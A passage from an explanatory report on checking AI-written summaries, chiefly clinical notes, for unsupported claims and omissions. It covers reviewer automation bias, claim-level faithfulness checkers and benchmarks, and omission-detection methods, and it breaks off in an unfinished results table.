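The last column counts a flagged omission as covered even if the clinician ignored it, so it measures what was on the screen more than what anyone noticed. The share of omissions that clinicians themselves found rose by 9.9 percentage points, which could be chance in a trial of this size (p = 0.08). The flags did not clearly improve the edited summaries. According to a model's relabelling of 70 of them, editing cut the omission rate by about 12 points whether or not the clinician had seen flags.

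The clinicians' apparent failure to find omissions was partly due to disagreement about what counted as one. A language model had drawn up the list of true omissions, using a human-written summary to judge what was important. Without flags, the clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per document, and only about 15% of their highlights matched the list. Other conditions favored the clinicians, who were co-authors of the study, knew to look for omissions, and spent more than 11 minutes on each document.

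When reviewers worked without flags, they removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that the model had labelled unsupported and left about half unchanged, even after a careful review.

Figures from routine use are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. The survey *Ambient AI in primary care* included 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe and evaluated 356 of them. They were checking notes of their own consultations, and the 18% in which they reported omissions is probably an undercount.

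Heavy editing does not prove that reviewers catch errors either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them. This is compatible with Biro and colleagues' result, because a physician can shorten a message and soften its tone while leaving a wrong dose in place.

All of these detection rates come from medicine, so a team that summarises contracts or tribunal hearings should measure how often its own reviewers find errors before assuming they do better or worse.

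### Drafts, time pressure and rare errors

People who check a machine's work often accept it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. A ready-made draft encourages this because the reviewer starts from the facts the machine selected. A doctor writing up Mrs Hale's call from the record would come across the allergy, but a doctor reading summary C, which omits it, would have to think to check the record for allergies.

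A wrong detail can also make a draft look more careful. A reviewer skimming for anything odd would probably miss the exact dates that scribes in the census wrote in place of "yesterday". Fox and colleagues call this an inference, since they counted what the products wrote and did not test what a signing clinician would catch. The *CARE* trial cannot show whether drafts cause people to miss more errors, because every reader had one. It shows only how much people miss when reviewing drafts.

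Hurried reviewers have less time to connect a statement with the rest of the record. In a small validation exercise by Fox and colleagues, a physician on the team graded the severity of 24 facts, each shown with its full transcript. This took under eight minutes, or about 20 seconds per fact, and the physician's grades matched the model's on only 9. Later that day, the physician reviewed the 15 disagreements with the model's grades and reasons on screen, and raised five to critical. One of the five was a cough that had seemed trivial until the physician considered it alongside findings in the patient's calf. Together they suggested a blood clot in the lung.

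Fox and colleagues attribute the five changes to context not weighed in the fast pass. This explanation is plausible, and the cough supports it. But all five changes moved towards the model's grade, which would also have happened if the physician had deferred to the model.

Rare errors make attention harder to sustain. If one summary in 20 is defective, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 95% of the time and may never learn about the mistakes. Delegates at a workshop run by the British medicines regulator used the term "reliance bias" for clinicians' tendency to check less as a product proves reliable. A better model could therefore reduce undetected errors by less than its own error rate suggests. For example, if defects fall from 10 to 5 per 100 summaries but reviewers relax and catch 30% of them instead of 60%, the number missed falls only from 4 to 3.5.

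### When reviewers accept what they are shown

Reviewers may also be too ready to accept a flag. Fox and colleagues had two clinicians check suspected errors from their census without seeing which ones the panel of models had upheld or rejected. The first, a physician author, reviewed 21 upheld and 9 rejected errors, each with the full note and transcript, and judged 29 of the 30 genuine, including all 9 rejections. The second, who had no other part in the study, reviewed 12 upheld and 4 rejected errors and judged all 16 genuine.

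There are two explanations. Nearly all the items may have been real errors, since the rejected ones came from a group that the panel had rated important. Or clinicians may tend to say yes when asked to check a suspected error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their sittings which explanation is right. The clinicians did not know the panel's verdict, but every item they checked was still an alleged error, and the team had planted no false alarms.

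Other evidence suggests that clinicians do not approve everything they are shown. The ten clinicians in Bergman and colleagues' study disagreed with each other too often for all of them to have approved nearly every flag. In the *CARE* trial, clinicians highlighted only 52.2% of the omissions that the system had flagged for them. The physician author in the census was also asked whether each of ten omissions that the panel had rejected was real and should have been counted. The physician answered for eight and said no each time. This physician therefore did not always say yes, but the question's wording implied that the study had not counted these items, so "no" was also the answer that agreed with the panel.

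The sittings are therefore good evidence that a clinician can defend most of the census findings, but they are only weak evidence of how many false alarms the panel let through. Including some flags already known to be false would have directly tested how often the panel missed them.

### Ways to make review more reliable

Hiding the machine's verdict from reviewers is easy and changes how their answers can be interpreted. Fox and colleagues call a clinician's answer an endorsement if the verdict is visible and a measurement if it is hidden. Their physician endorsed all 24 decisions in three stages where the item had to show the decision. In a stage that hid the model's severity grades, the physician gave the same grade as the model on 14 of 20 facts. This gap is a reason to discount approval rates from reviewers who could see the verdict, although it does not measure the effect of blinding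 because the tasks were different.

Hiding who wrote a text is more difficult. Reviewers in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) associated grammatical mistakes with human writers, and some suspected that AI had written a summary because it had no mistakes. Correcting spelling and matching the layout before review would remove some of these clues.

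A second reviewer who works independently can find errors the first missed. If each finds a third of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they find 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%, but if both miss the same errors, they still find only a third. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that when a clinician is paired with a language model, the second reader improves safety only if it fails on different cases from the first.

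The overlap between two reviewers' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 30 genuine errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are the same. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If the first reviewer also found 75% of all errors, there are 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 in total. Together the two found 36, so they missed 4. The true number missed is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors, which makes the overlap larger than it would be if all errors were equally easy to find.

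Adjudication, in which a third person settles disagreements between reviewers, doesn't catch errors that both reviewers missed, because only disagreements reach the adjudicator. For example, Courvoisier and colleagues' recheck of trial abstracts overturned labels that had already been double coded and adjudicated. When experts disagree as much as the clinicians in Bergman and colleagues' study did, the final label also depends heavily on who adjudicates.

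A team can estimate how reliably its reviewers find errors by seeding some drafts with known errors, mixing those drafts into the normal queue and counting how many of the errors the reviewers catch. If they catch 26 of 40, their estimated sensitivity is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 78%. The queue should also include drafts that the team has checked and found sound, because otherwise a reviewer who flags everything would look perfect. In live work, someone must remove the seeded drafts before anyone can use them.

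Convincing omissions are hard to make. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and 55 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Seeded errors should also match the mix of real ones, because a reviewer who catches every absurd dose may still miss a possible diagnosis that the draft presents as certain.

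Linking each claim to its source passage saves reviewers from searching and replaces a general reading with the kind of narrow question on which people agree well. The evidence that links help reviewers catch mistakes is indirect. In one of the endorsement stages, the physician compared ten extracted facts with their cited quotations and found all ten supported, but this tested the extraction rather than the usefulness of links. Links don't help reviewers find omissions such as a missing allergy, because there is no claim to link from, and a passage taken out of context can make a wrong claim look well supported. Reviewers therefore also need access to the full documents. In the study by Fox and colleagues, the physician declined to judge two omissions after seeing only part of the note.

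To catch omissions, reviewers can list the facts they expect in the summary before they open the draft. Mrs Hale's colleague would read the consultation record, write down "cough, possible infection, penicillin allergy, doxycycline, when to ring back", and then look for each item in the summary. A 2022 paper from the group that created the PriMock57 consultations proposed checklists after expert evaluators had disagreed substantially about generated notes. Listing facts first also helps language models detect omissions, but this doesn't prove that it helps people. Instructions meant to improve clinicians' thinking do not always work. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing, a set of prompts to stop and reconsider a first impression, failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. A checklist gives reviewers something more concrete to do, and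 a team can test whether it is worth the extra time by deliberately removing facts from some summaries and comparing how many of these omissions reviewers catch with and without it.

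## Checking each statement against the source

Reviewers agree most when they judge one specific fact with the evidence in front of them. Automated faithfulness checks also judge one fact at a time. A program splits the summary into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. It then retrieves the source passages relevant to each claim, decides whether they support it, and combines the verdicts into a score.

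### One summary, claim by claim

Summary C of Mrs Hale's telephone consultation, which invents an examination and omits her allergy, splits into nine claims.

| Claim in summary C | Passage in the record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Hale is 71 | "Mrs Hale, 71" | Supported |
| She has a cough | "has had a cough" | Supported |
| The cough has lasted two weeks | "for two weeks" | Supported |
| She has no fever | "with no fever" | Supported |
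| Someone examined her | None | Not addressed |
| She definitely has a chest infection | "may have a chest infection" | Partly supported |
| The doctor prescribed doxycycline | "prescribes doxycycline" | Supported |
| The course lasts five days | "for five days" | Supported |
| She should ring back if short of breath | "asks her to ring back" | Supported |

Splitting a response into statements helps because one bad detail is easy to miss among many good ones. According to *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), scoring a whole response at once dilutes the error signal.

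Mrs Hale's record is short enough for the checker to compare every claim with all of it. Some patients' records run to hundreds of pages, according to *DOSSIER*, which describes a system for checking claims against them, so a program usually has to search for the passages relevant to each claim. An embedding model converts each claim and each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then gives the checker the passages whose numbers are closest to the claim's.

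The usual verdicts are supported, contradicted and not addressed. The claim of a definite chest infection fits none of these well, because the record supports only part of it. *VeriFact* labels both contradicted and partly supported claims "not supported", and labels claims that the record never mentions "not addressed". A "not addressed" claim may be invented, or the writer may have learned it elsewhere, so it needs different follow-up from a "not supported" one.

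Some checkers also consult material outside the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* runs four split-and-verify methods on GPT-5.4 and checks each claim against both the source and web search results, so a true claim could pass even if it isn't in the source.

The standard score is

faithfulness score = supported claims ÷ all claims,

which for summary C is 7 ÷ 9, or about 0.78. FActScore, a 2023 method for checking generated biographies against Wikipedia, made this ratio popular. Like the error rate by claim, it ignores the missing allergy. Finding omissions takes a list of key facts that the summary ought to contain.

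### What an average conceals

The score gives every claim equal weight, so a 50-claim summary with one error scores 0.98 whether it gets the patient's allergy wrong or misstates their age by a year.

Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, used a language model to check summaries of data from a cancer-care app and report a mean FactScore of 0.992. On a separate faithfulness score, 23 of the 103 summaries scored below the maximum. One gave the wrong body weight, and another listed as upcoming a chemotherapy appointment that the patient had already attended. Other summaries lost marks for a reason unrelated to faithfulness: they did not name the patient in every sentence, as the prompt required. The high average and the count of imperfect scores are therefore not much use until someone reads the individual failures.

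An alternative to averaging is to require every part to pass. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) applies this rule to complex claims, counting each as supported only if all its subclaims are. Applied to whole summaries, the rule would correctly fail C, but each additional claim would give the checker another chance to reject a sound summary by mistake. If a checker correctly accepts 89% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, a summary with nine supported claims passes only 0.89^9, or about 35%, of the time. For high-stakes work, it seems better to give the reviewer the failed claims, with the passages the checker used and a severity grade for each, and to treat the average as a rough way to compare systems.

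### Four ways to decide whether a claim has support

Textual entailment models take two texts and estimate the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. SummaC (2022) applied them to pairs of source and summary sentences. In its simplest version, each summary sentence gets the score of the source sentence that best supports it. This works poorly when the support is spread over several source sentences.

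Small entailment models can fail badly on specialised documents. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used one to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials and compared its scores with one annotator's ratings of 51 of them. The correlation was 0.30 with the overall ratings and −0.06 with the ratings for unsupported claims, which were the most common fault. The model probably had trouble matching even sound sentences to long, structured trial records, since the average probability of support was only 0.16 to 0.25 for each of the three language models that wrote the summaries. Williams argues instead that a plausible addition gets a normal score because it does not contradict the record, but this is doubtful because entailment models have a "neither" category for such additions.

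Question-based methods generate questions from the summary, answer them once from the summary and once from the source, and compare the answers. For summary C, "How long is the course of doxycycline?" gets "five days" from both texts. "What confirmed the chest infection?" gets "an examination" from the summary and no answer from the record, which exposes the error. QAFactEval, also from 2022, is one such method. Malin and colleagues point out that the result depends on both the model that writes the questions and the model that answers them, and that the approach works better for facts stated outright than for facts a reader must infer.

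The third approach is to train a small model specifically for checking. AlignScore (2023) uses a single model, trained on several related tasks, to score how well a source supports a claim. MiniCheck (2024) was trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) credit MiniCheck with showing that a small model could match GPT-4 at this job. MiniCheck remains a common baseline, and *InFi-Check* (2026) lists its average macro-F1 score as 81.4 on six benchmarks. Macro-F1 averages a checker's performance on supported and unsupported claims.

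The fourth method is to give a general-purpose language model the claim and the source and ask whether the source supports the claim. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such models and MiniCheck on examples from 14 benchmarks. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved nearly every model's results. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, with a macro-F1 of 88.7, against 81.2 for MiniCheck. MiniCheck, a small model, did about as well as the larger ones on ordinary claims but worse on claims that required several steps of reasoning.

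### How accurate checkers are in late 2026

The main public comparison is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Its leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity (the share of unsupported claims caught) and specificity (the share of supported claims accepted). Guessing would score 50%. In November 2026 the best published average was 79.5%, and the top five systems were within a percentage point of each other. All five are decision models, a type released in 2026 that answers a closed question with a probability instead of generating text.

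Hobbs and Hinson ran two commercial decision models on all 29,320 test claims. They also ran their own product, GauntletScore, which combines those two with a general-purpose frontier model and rejects a claim only when at least two of the three models find evidence against it.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Unsupported claims caught in long news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
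| Decision model A | 89.1% | 66.6% | 21 of 57 |
| Decision model B | 88.4% | 66.3% | 19 of 57 |
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 33 of 57 |

Used alone, a leading type of checker misses about a third of unsupported claims, and nearly two thirds in summaries of full-length news articles. Part of GauntletScore's advantage on the articles comes from checking multi-sentence summaries one sentence at a time, which explains 8 of the 15 claims it got right and model A got wrong. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model alone did about as well as the combination, accepting 79.7% of supported claims and catching 79.5% of unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they finalized the system before the test and released its verdict on every claim.

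If only 3% of claims were unsupported, about one in six of model A's flags would be right.

Some of the apparent failures are probably errors in the benchmark. Seo and colleagues took 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. People rechecked the examples where capable models gave a well-argued answer that differed from the label, and judged 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, about 16% of the sample. Correcting the labels moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among the models compared. For the long news articles, the number of examples labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. If the full dataset has the same problem, checkers catch more of the real errors in those articles than the table shows. But Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16% to the full datasets, and their recheck would have missed any wrong label that no model disputed.

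Accuracy also varies more between types of document than between leading checkers. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy ranged from 60% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, to 91% on REVEAL, a set of reasoning steps. A hospital or law firm therefore can't use the leaderboard to determine its own error rate.

### VeriFact's comparison with clinicians

The largest test on hospital records is the one for *VeriFact*. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes its final dataset, which covers 100 patients from the MIMIC-III hospital database. Each patient has two accounts of the hospital stay, one by a clinician and one by a language model. The team split each account into sentences and also into atomic claims, which gave 13,070 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's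 other notes, and the majority label became the answer key. When all three disagreed, further clinicians settled the label.

The system splits the patient's notes into facts, retrieves the most relevant ones for each statement, and has a language model choose one of the same three labels. In the published study, the system had 93.2% agreement with the clinicians' key, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*.

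The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the system checks facts better than clinicians do. The first compares the system with a majority vote, which cancels out many individual mistakes. The second compares individual clinicians with each other, so a mistake by either one counts against them. If two clinicians are each right 94% of the time and make independent mistakes on a two-way choice, they will agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or about 88.7%, of statements. An agreement rate of 88.5% is therefore what one would expect if individual clinicians are about as accurate as the system.

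The 88.5% is clinicians' average agreement on atomic claims from model-written summaries, the type of statement on which they agreed most. It is not the score of an especially good pair of clinicians. In the preprint, the system's best result was 92.7%, on sentences from those summaries, where clinicians agreed 84.7% of the time. On the atomic claims, it reached 88.8%. Both results slightly overstate the system's performance because each was the best of several configurations scored on the same labels.

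High overall agreement is also weak evidence of agreement on the statements that matter most. When at least one clinician had marked an atomic claim from a model-written summary as not supported, agreement among the three clinicians fell to 34%. Selecting claims with a "not supported" vote automatically lowers agreement, but 34% is about what would result if two clinicians agreed and the third differed on nearly every claim. Clinicians rarely judged a claim "not supported" unanimously, so the answer key is least certain for the claims the checker most needs to judge correctly.

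### Word overlap on hotel summaries

Sophisticated checkers looked less effective in a study outside medicine. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) examined short promotional highlights that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. For 120 of these highlights, they compared automatic scores with the share of people who saw a hallucination, based on about 20 usable human judgements per highlight.

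| Comparison of highlight with source | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| Newer entailment model | 0.67 |
| Shared words | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.12 |
| Older entailment model | 0.08 |

Counting how many of the highlight's words appear in the description beat every other method except the newer entailment model. This probably works because an invented attraction adds words that aren't in the description. One highlight in the paper mentions views of the Hudson River, but the hotel is in Dubai. Counting shared words would do much worse on errors like those in summary C, because that summary takes most of its wording from Mrs Hale's record.

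Schmidtová and colleagues then asked language models to mark the exact words that were wrong. In highlights of the longer descriptions, GPT-4o marked 258 passages, while two groups of people marked 176 and 154. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but its marks were mostly correct. The human marks were a poor standard, however. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample found no real error in slightly over half of the marked passages. The study also does not show that word overlap beats a language model at the same job, because the language models were given a harder task and different data. All the models tested are now well behind the best available. It is still worth running a cheap baseline on one's own documents before paying for anything more elaborate.

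### How claim checks go wrong

**Splitting text into claims can change its meaning.** *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a model had extracted from longer answers. Only one misstated the original, and 13 made no sense without context. Clinical prose is harder to split. A summary in the *VeriFact* study listed several tests and several conditions they had ruled out, and splitting it produced the claim that a heart ultrasound "showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis", an infection around the eye.

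A splitter can also accidentally correct an error. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example of a wrong birth date that becomes correct in the extracted claim, so a false answer gets a high score. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* guards against this by telling the model to copy claims word for word.

Splitting a statement into smaller claims can also easily lose the links between facts. One hospital summary said that a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock, but according to the notes, the intubation was for a procedure. *VeriFact* checked the statement as one claim and caught the error. If the statement had been split into "the patient was intubated" and "the patient had worsening septic shock", both claims might have passed.

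**Retrieval can miss the evidence.** If the search does not return the passage that supports a true statement, the checker will label the statement unsupported. The number of facts retrieved affected *VeriFact*'s accuracy more than any other setting, and accuracy was still rising at 50 facts per statement, the most the team's hardware allowed. The checker can also approve an error if the search returns an old note that supports a claim but misses the later note that corrects it.

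**Negation, dates and numbers need exact reading.** "No history of diabetes" and "history of diabetes" differ by one word, and embedding scores may barely separate them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) uses explicit rules for negation, timing and numerical values instead of a language model. On 3,786 statements from 104 hospital summaries, the rules reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. But rigid rules can also reject supported claims. GauntletScore's rule for comparing numbers caught 29 unsupported claims and rejected 107 supported ones. Language models misread dates too. In the cancer-care study, the checker flagged "Nov 21st" as wrong because the data had "Nov 21st, 2025", which looks like the checker's mistake.

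**Checking some claims takes several steps of inference.** To check that a patient's kidney function worsened during a hospital stay, a checker has to find at least two test results, put them in date order and know whether a higher or lower value is worse. In the study by Seo and colleagues, MiniCheck's macro-F1 was 82.0 on examples from LLM-AggreFact but 59.3 on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex formats. Training a similar small model on synthetic multi-step examples raised its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0, still below o1's 75.1.

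**Some claims have more than one fair reading.** *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) discusses a news summary about Angela Merkel's reaction to "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article supports the summary if it means that Merkel was reacting to Brexit and to Trump's comments on climate change, but not if it means that Trump commented on both. In the ambiguous examples that Seo and colleagues found, the most common cause of ambiguity was incomplete or indirect information in the source. The two best models in their main comparison agreed on 85.3% of clear examples and 69.2% of ambiguous ones. A checker should be able to return "ambiguous" for such claims, just as a human reviewer should be able to choose "either is reasonable".

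**The source may be wrong.** *VeriFact* can retrieve a misdiagnosis and treat it as true even after clinicians correct it in a later note. Showing the date and author of each supporting passage gives a reviewer a chance to notice the error.

A team that uses a checker to correct text needs a different check, preferably by people, to measure the remaining error rate. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that rewrites each claim its checker rejects and tests it again, up to three times. This may well remove errors, but the final text consists largely of claims the checker accepted, including any errors it missed.

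### Quoted evidence for extracted values

Extractions allow a stricter version of the same check. The system must return each value with the exact source text it came from and the location of that text. A program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the document, ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks, and that the value appears in the quotation. This takes very little computation and almost always catches invented quotations.

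A genuine quotation can still support the wrong value. Suppose a system extracts 412 as the number of patients randomised in a trial and quotes "Of 412 patients screened, 260 were randomised". The quotation is accurate and contains the number 412, but the correct value is 260. A system can also enter a contract's signature date as its effective date, or correctly quote a clause that a later amendment replaced. Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message that credited a lawyer with an appeal he had only written about. A quotation containing his name and the case would have seemed to support the false claim.

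Reviewers have to check more than whether a cited value appears in the source. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, a study of model-written explanations of patients' risk, evaluators first confirmed that each cited value, such as a heart rate of 120, was in the record. They then read the original notes to see whether the context fitted, and separately looked for undocumented inferences, such as homelessness guessed from demographic data. The same three checks would work for contracts or trial reports.

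Quotations, like links, don't reveal missing content. If the system reports that a contract has no termination clause, someone has to search the whole document or run a second extraction designed to find one. A field that should hold several values needs the same check, because the list can be incomplete even if every quotation is correct.

Hospitals have also begun to attach sources to summaries. NYU Langone links every fact in its AI-generated summaries to the original note, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. Gao, Ratliff and colleagues built citations for each claim into Scout, a tool at Duke for searching health records. In September 2026 the US federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit proposed requiring a human to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI, according to Hobbs and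 Hinson. Verifying a quotation should include reading enough of the surrounding judgment to see whether the court was stating its own view or summarising an argument it went on to reject.

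## Checking for what was left out

A checker that goes through summary C claim by claim will miss the omission of Mrs Hale's penicillin allergy, because no claim mentions it. The checker can test a statement by looking for support in the source, but to find an omission it has to read the source, work out what the reader needs and notice what the summary leaves out.

Language models are much worse at noticing deletions than additions, even when they don't have to judge importance. In AbsenceBench, a 2025 test by Fu and colleagues that used no medical text, models received a document and an edited copy and had to find the changes. Fox and colleagues report that the models' F1 scores on insertions ranged from 86.2% to 99.5%, depending on the kind of text, and were on average 56.9% lower on deletions. Marking each gap with a placeholder recovered much of the loss, but someone checking a summary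 can't do that without already knowing what is missing.

A second difficulty is that the importance of an omission depends on what the reader is trying to decide. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tired, dizzy patient who had recently explored the mountains in Vermont. A summary for her doctor can normally leave out the trip, but not if the doctor suspects Lyme disease, which people catch from ticks.

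### Listing the facts first

The usual way around both difficulties is to decide what the output should contain before looking at it:

1. State who will use the output and what for.
2. Read the source alone and list the key facts it establishes, one per line, each with the passage that supports it.
3. Grade each fact by how much its loss would matter for that use, following a written severity rubric.
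4. Look for each fact in the output and mark it present, partly present or absent.

The results give a completeness score, which researchers also call recall:

completeness = key facts present ÷ all key facts.

A severity-weighted version adds up weights instead of counting facts:

weighted completeness = total weight of key facts present ÷ total weight of all key facts.

Here is the method applied to two summaries of Mrs Hale's consultation, with critical facts weighted 1 and supporting facts 0.5.

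| Key fact | Weight | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to penicillin | 1 | Present | Absent |
| Possible chest infection | 1 | Present | Present, but stated as certain |
| Doxycycline for five days | 1 | Present | Present |
| Ring back if short of breath | 1 | Present | Present |
| Cough for two weeks | 0.5 | Present | Present |
| No fever | 0.5 | Absent | Present |

Summaries B and C each contain five of the six facts, so both have an unweighted completeness of 0.83. C's overstated diagnosis counts as present because the faithfulness check already penalises it. With weighting, B scores 4.5 ÷ 5 = 0.90 and C scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80. That difference is still small for an omission that could lead a colleague to prescribe penicillin, and it depends on weights that someone chose. Reviewers therefore need the list of missing facts as well as the score.

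*MED-OMIT* introduced this approach for clinical summaries. GPT-4 lists the facts in a consultation, finds those missing from the summary and drafts up to ten possible diagnoses. It then grades how much each fact matters to those diagnoses, with a penalty of 1 for a critical omission, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other. A second measure, uniqueness, protects facts that are the only evidence for or against a diagnosis. If fever, headache and chills all point to inflammation, each scores 1/3, because a doctor could still suspect inflammation without one of them. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only clue to a listeria infection, it scores 1, however unlikely the infection. Each omitted fact counts at the higher of its two scores, and the summary's total is

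omission score = Σ max(importance, uniqueness), summed over the omitted facts.

The summary for the tired patient left out her low haemoglobin, with a weight of 1, and her slightly reduced heart function, with a weight of 0.5. It also left out her trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathlessness, each weighted 0.1, for a total of 1.8. The low weight for the absence of breathlessness is questionable, because the patient has heart failure and some swelling in her legs, and breathlessness is a typical sign that heart failure is getting worse. Schumacher and colleagues report that three doctors who reviewed 330 facts from the system broadly agreed with its judgements, but a model's importance grades need checking too.

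In *FineSurE*, Song, Su and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method for news. A model matches each key fact to the summary sentences that express it. Completeness is the share of key facts with a match, and conciseness is the share of sentences that match a key fact. In one example, a summary of an article about cheap holidays in Bulgaria covered three of four key facts, so its completeness was 75%. One of its three sentences, about a prince giving pilots free Bentleys, matched no key fact, so its conciseness was 66%. Measuring conciseness is useful because a summary that copied the entire source would have perfect completeness. Song and colleagues report that their method matched human judgement better than earlier ones, especially on these two measures.

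### A benchmark of missing facts

Fox and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether LLM judges notice omissions without such a list. They checked clinical notes against the consultation transcripts, then made flawed copies that each differed from the original by one error. In 298 of the 500 pairs, the flawed copy lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it has an added or altered statement. The main results exclude five omission pairs whose consultations the team had used during development, leaving 495 pairs, 293 of them omissions.

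The eight judge designs combine three choices: whether the prompt asks about faithfulness alone or completeness as well, whether the judge answers yes or no or gives a score from 0 to 10, and whether the team asks once or combines eight answers. The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed version lower than the version without the flaw. Ties count as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

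Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four of the eight designs had no instruction to look for omissions, so their results near 0.50 are unsurprising. But the four that covered completeness reached only 0.54 to 0.63.

A hospital has no error-free version of a note to compare against, so it needs a judge that can flag a note on its own. The best design that scored notes flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that chance could explain. The best yes/no design flagged 42.3% and 32.1%, respectively. A judge from a second model family did better on single notes, flagging 19.9% of those with omissions and 2.1% of complete ones. It was still worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content, with paired discrimination of 0.68 and 0.96, respectively.

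Fox and colleagues report that other studies mostly agree. Chen and colleagues (2026) planted defects in non-medical answer keys and found that models caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. Dahlberg and colleagues (2026) found that a clinical judge responded about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications, in three languages. The exception is Hussain and colleagues' 2026 study of mental health chatbots, where models had higher F1 scores for omissions than for hallucinations. F1 depends on how common each kind of error is, so that result may not contradict the others.

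### Why better questions were not enough

Fox and colleagues tried five remedies. Asking about completeness, asking for a score, and asking eight times all helped slightly, and combining them raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.50 to 0.63.

The fourth remedy was to reword the judge's prompt. The prompt for the team's production judge includes an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. The judge wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes under all three wordings. The added instruction is worth having, but the judge still misses about three quarters of omissions.

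The last remedy was prompt optimisation, in which a program repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. One rewrite scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on paired discrimination in the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. Teams that tune a prompt on a small set of documents will probably lose some of the gain on new documents.

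The judges in these tests had to answer without first reasoning at length. With reasoning allowed, one judge's paired discrimination on omissions in those 47 consultations rose from 0.57 to 0.67. That gain was larger than any of the five remedies produced alone, but the score was still far below the judges' scores on added content.

### Two methods that find some omissions

The first working method is a pipeline of model calls. The first call lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note. The second removes weak or duplicate facts, leaving about 38, and grades those by severity. The third checks the note for each fact, and a further call rechecks any that weren't found. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

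The list alone explains only part of the improvement. An ordinary judge given the pipeline's list, but still asked for one overall score, improved from 0.57 to 0.63 in paired discrimination on omissions. With room to reason as well, it reached 0.70. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact, with a similar list, raised the result to 0.79. A model can answer "Does the note record a penicillin allergy?" by checking the note, but to answer "Is anything missing?" it must think of possible omissions and weigh them all at once.

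How a team combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. Complete notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact in 38 barely changes the average. On the 47 new consultations, flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%. Both methods used the same verdicts and flagged 2.1% of complete notes.

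The second method is a single prompt from the optimisation program. The program had written instructions to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each, but the models testing the prompt couldn't reason at enough length to follow them. Once the team allowed long reasoning, the model gave nearly every complete note a perfect 10, so any lower score could flag a possible omission. The team ran the prompt three times and took the majority verdict.

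| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge giving an overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
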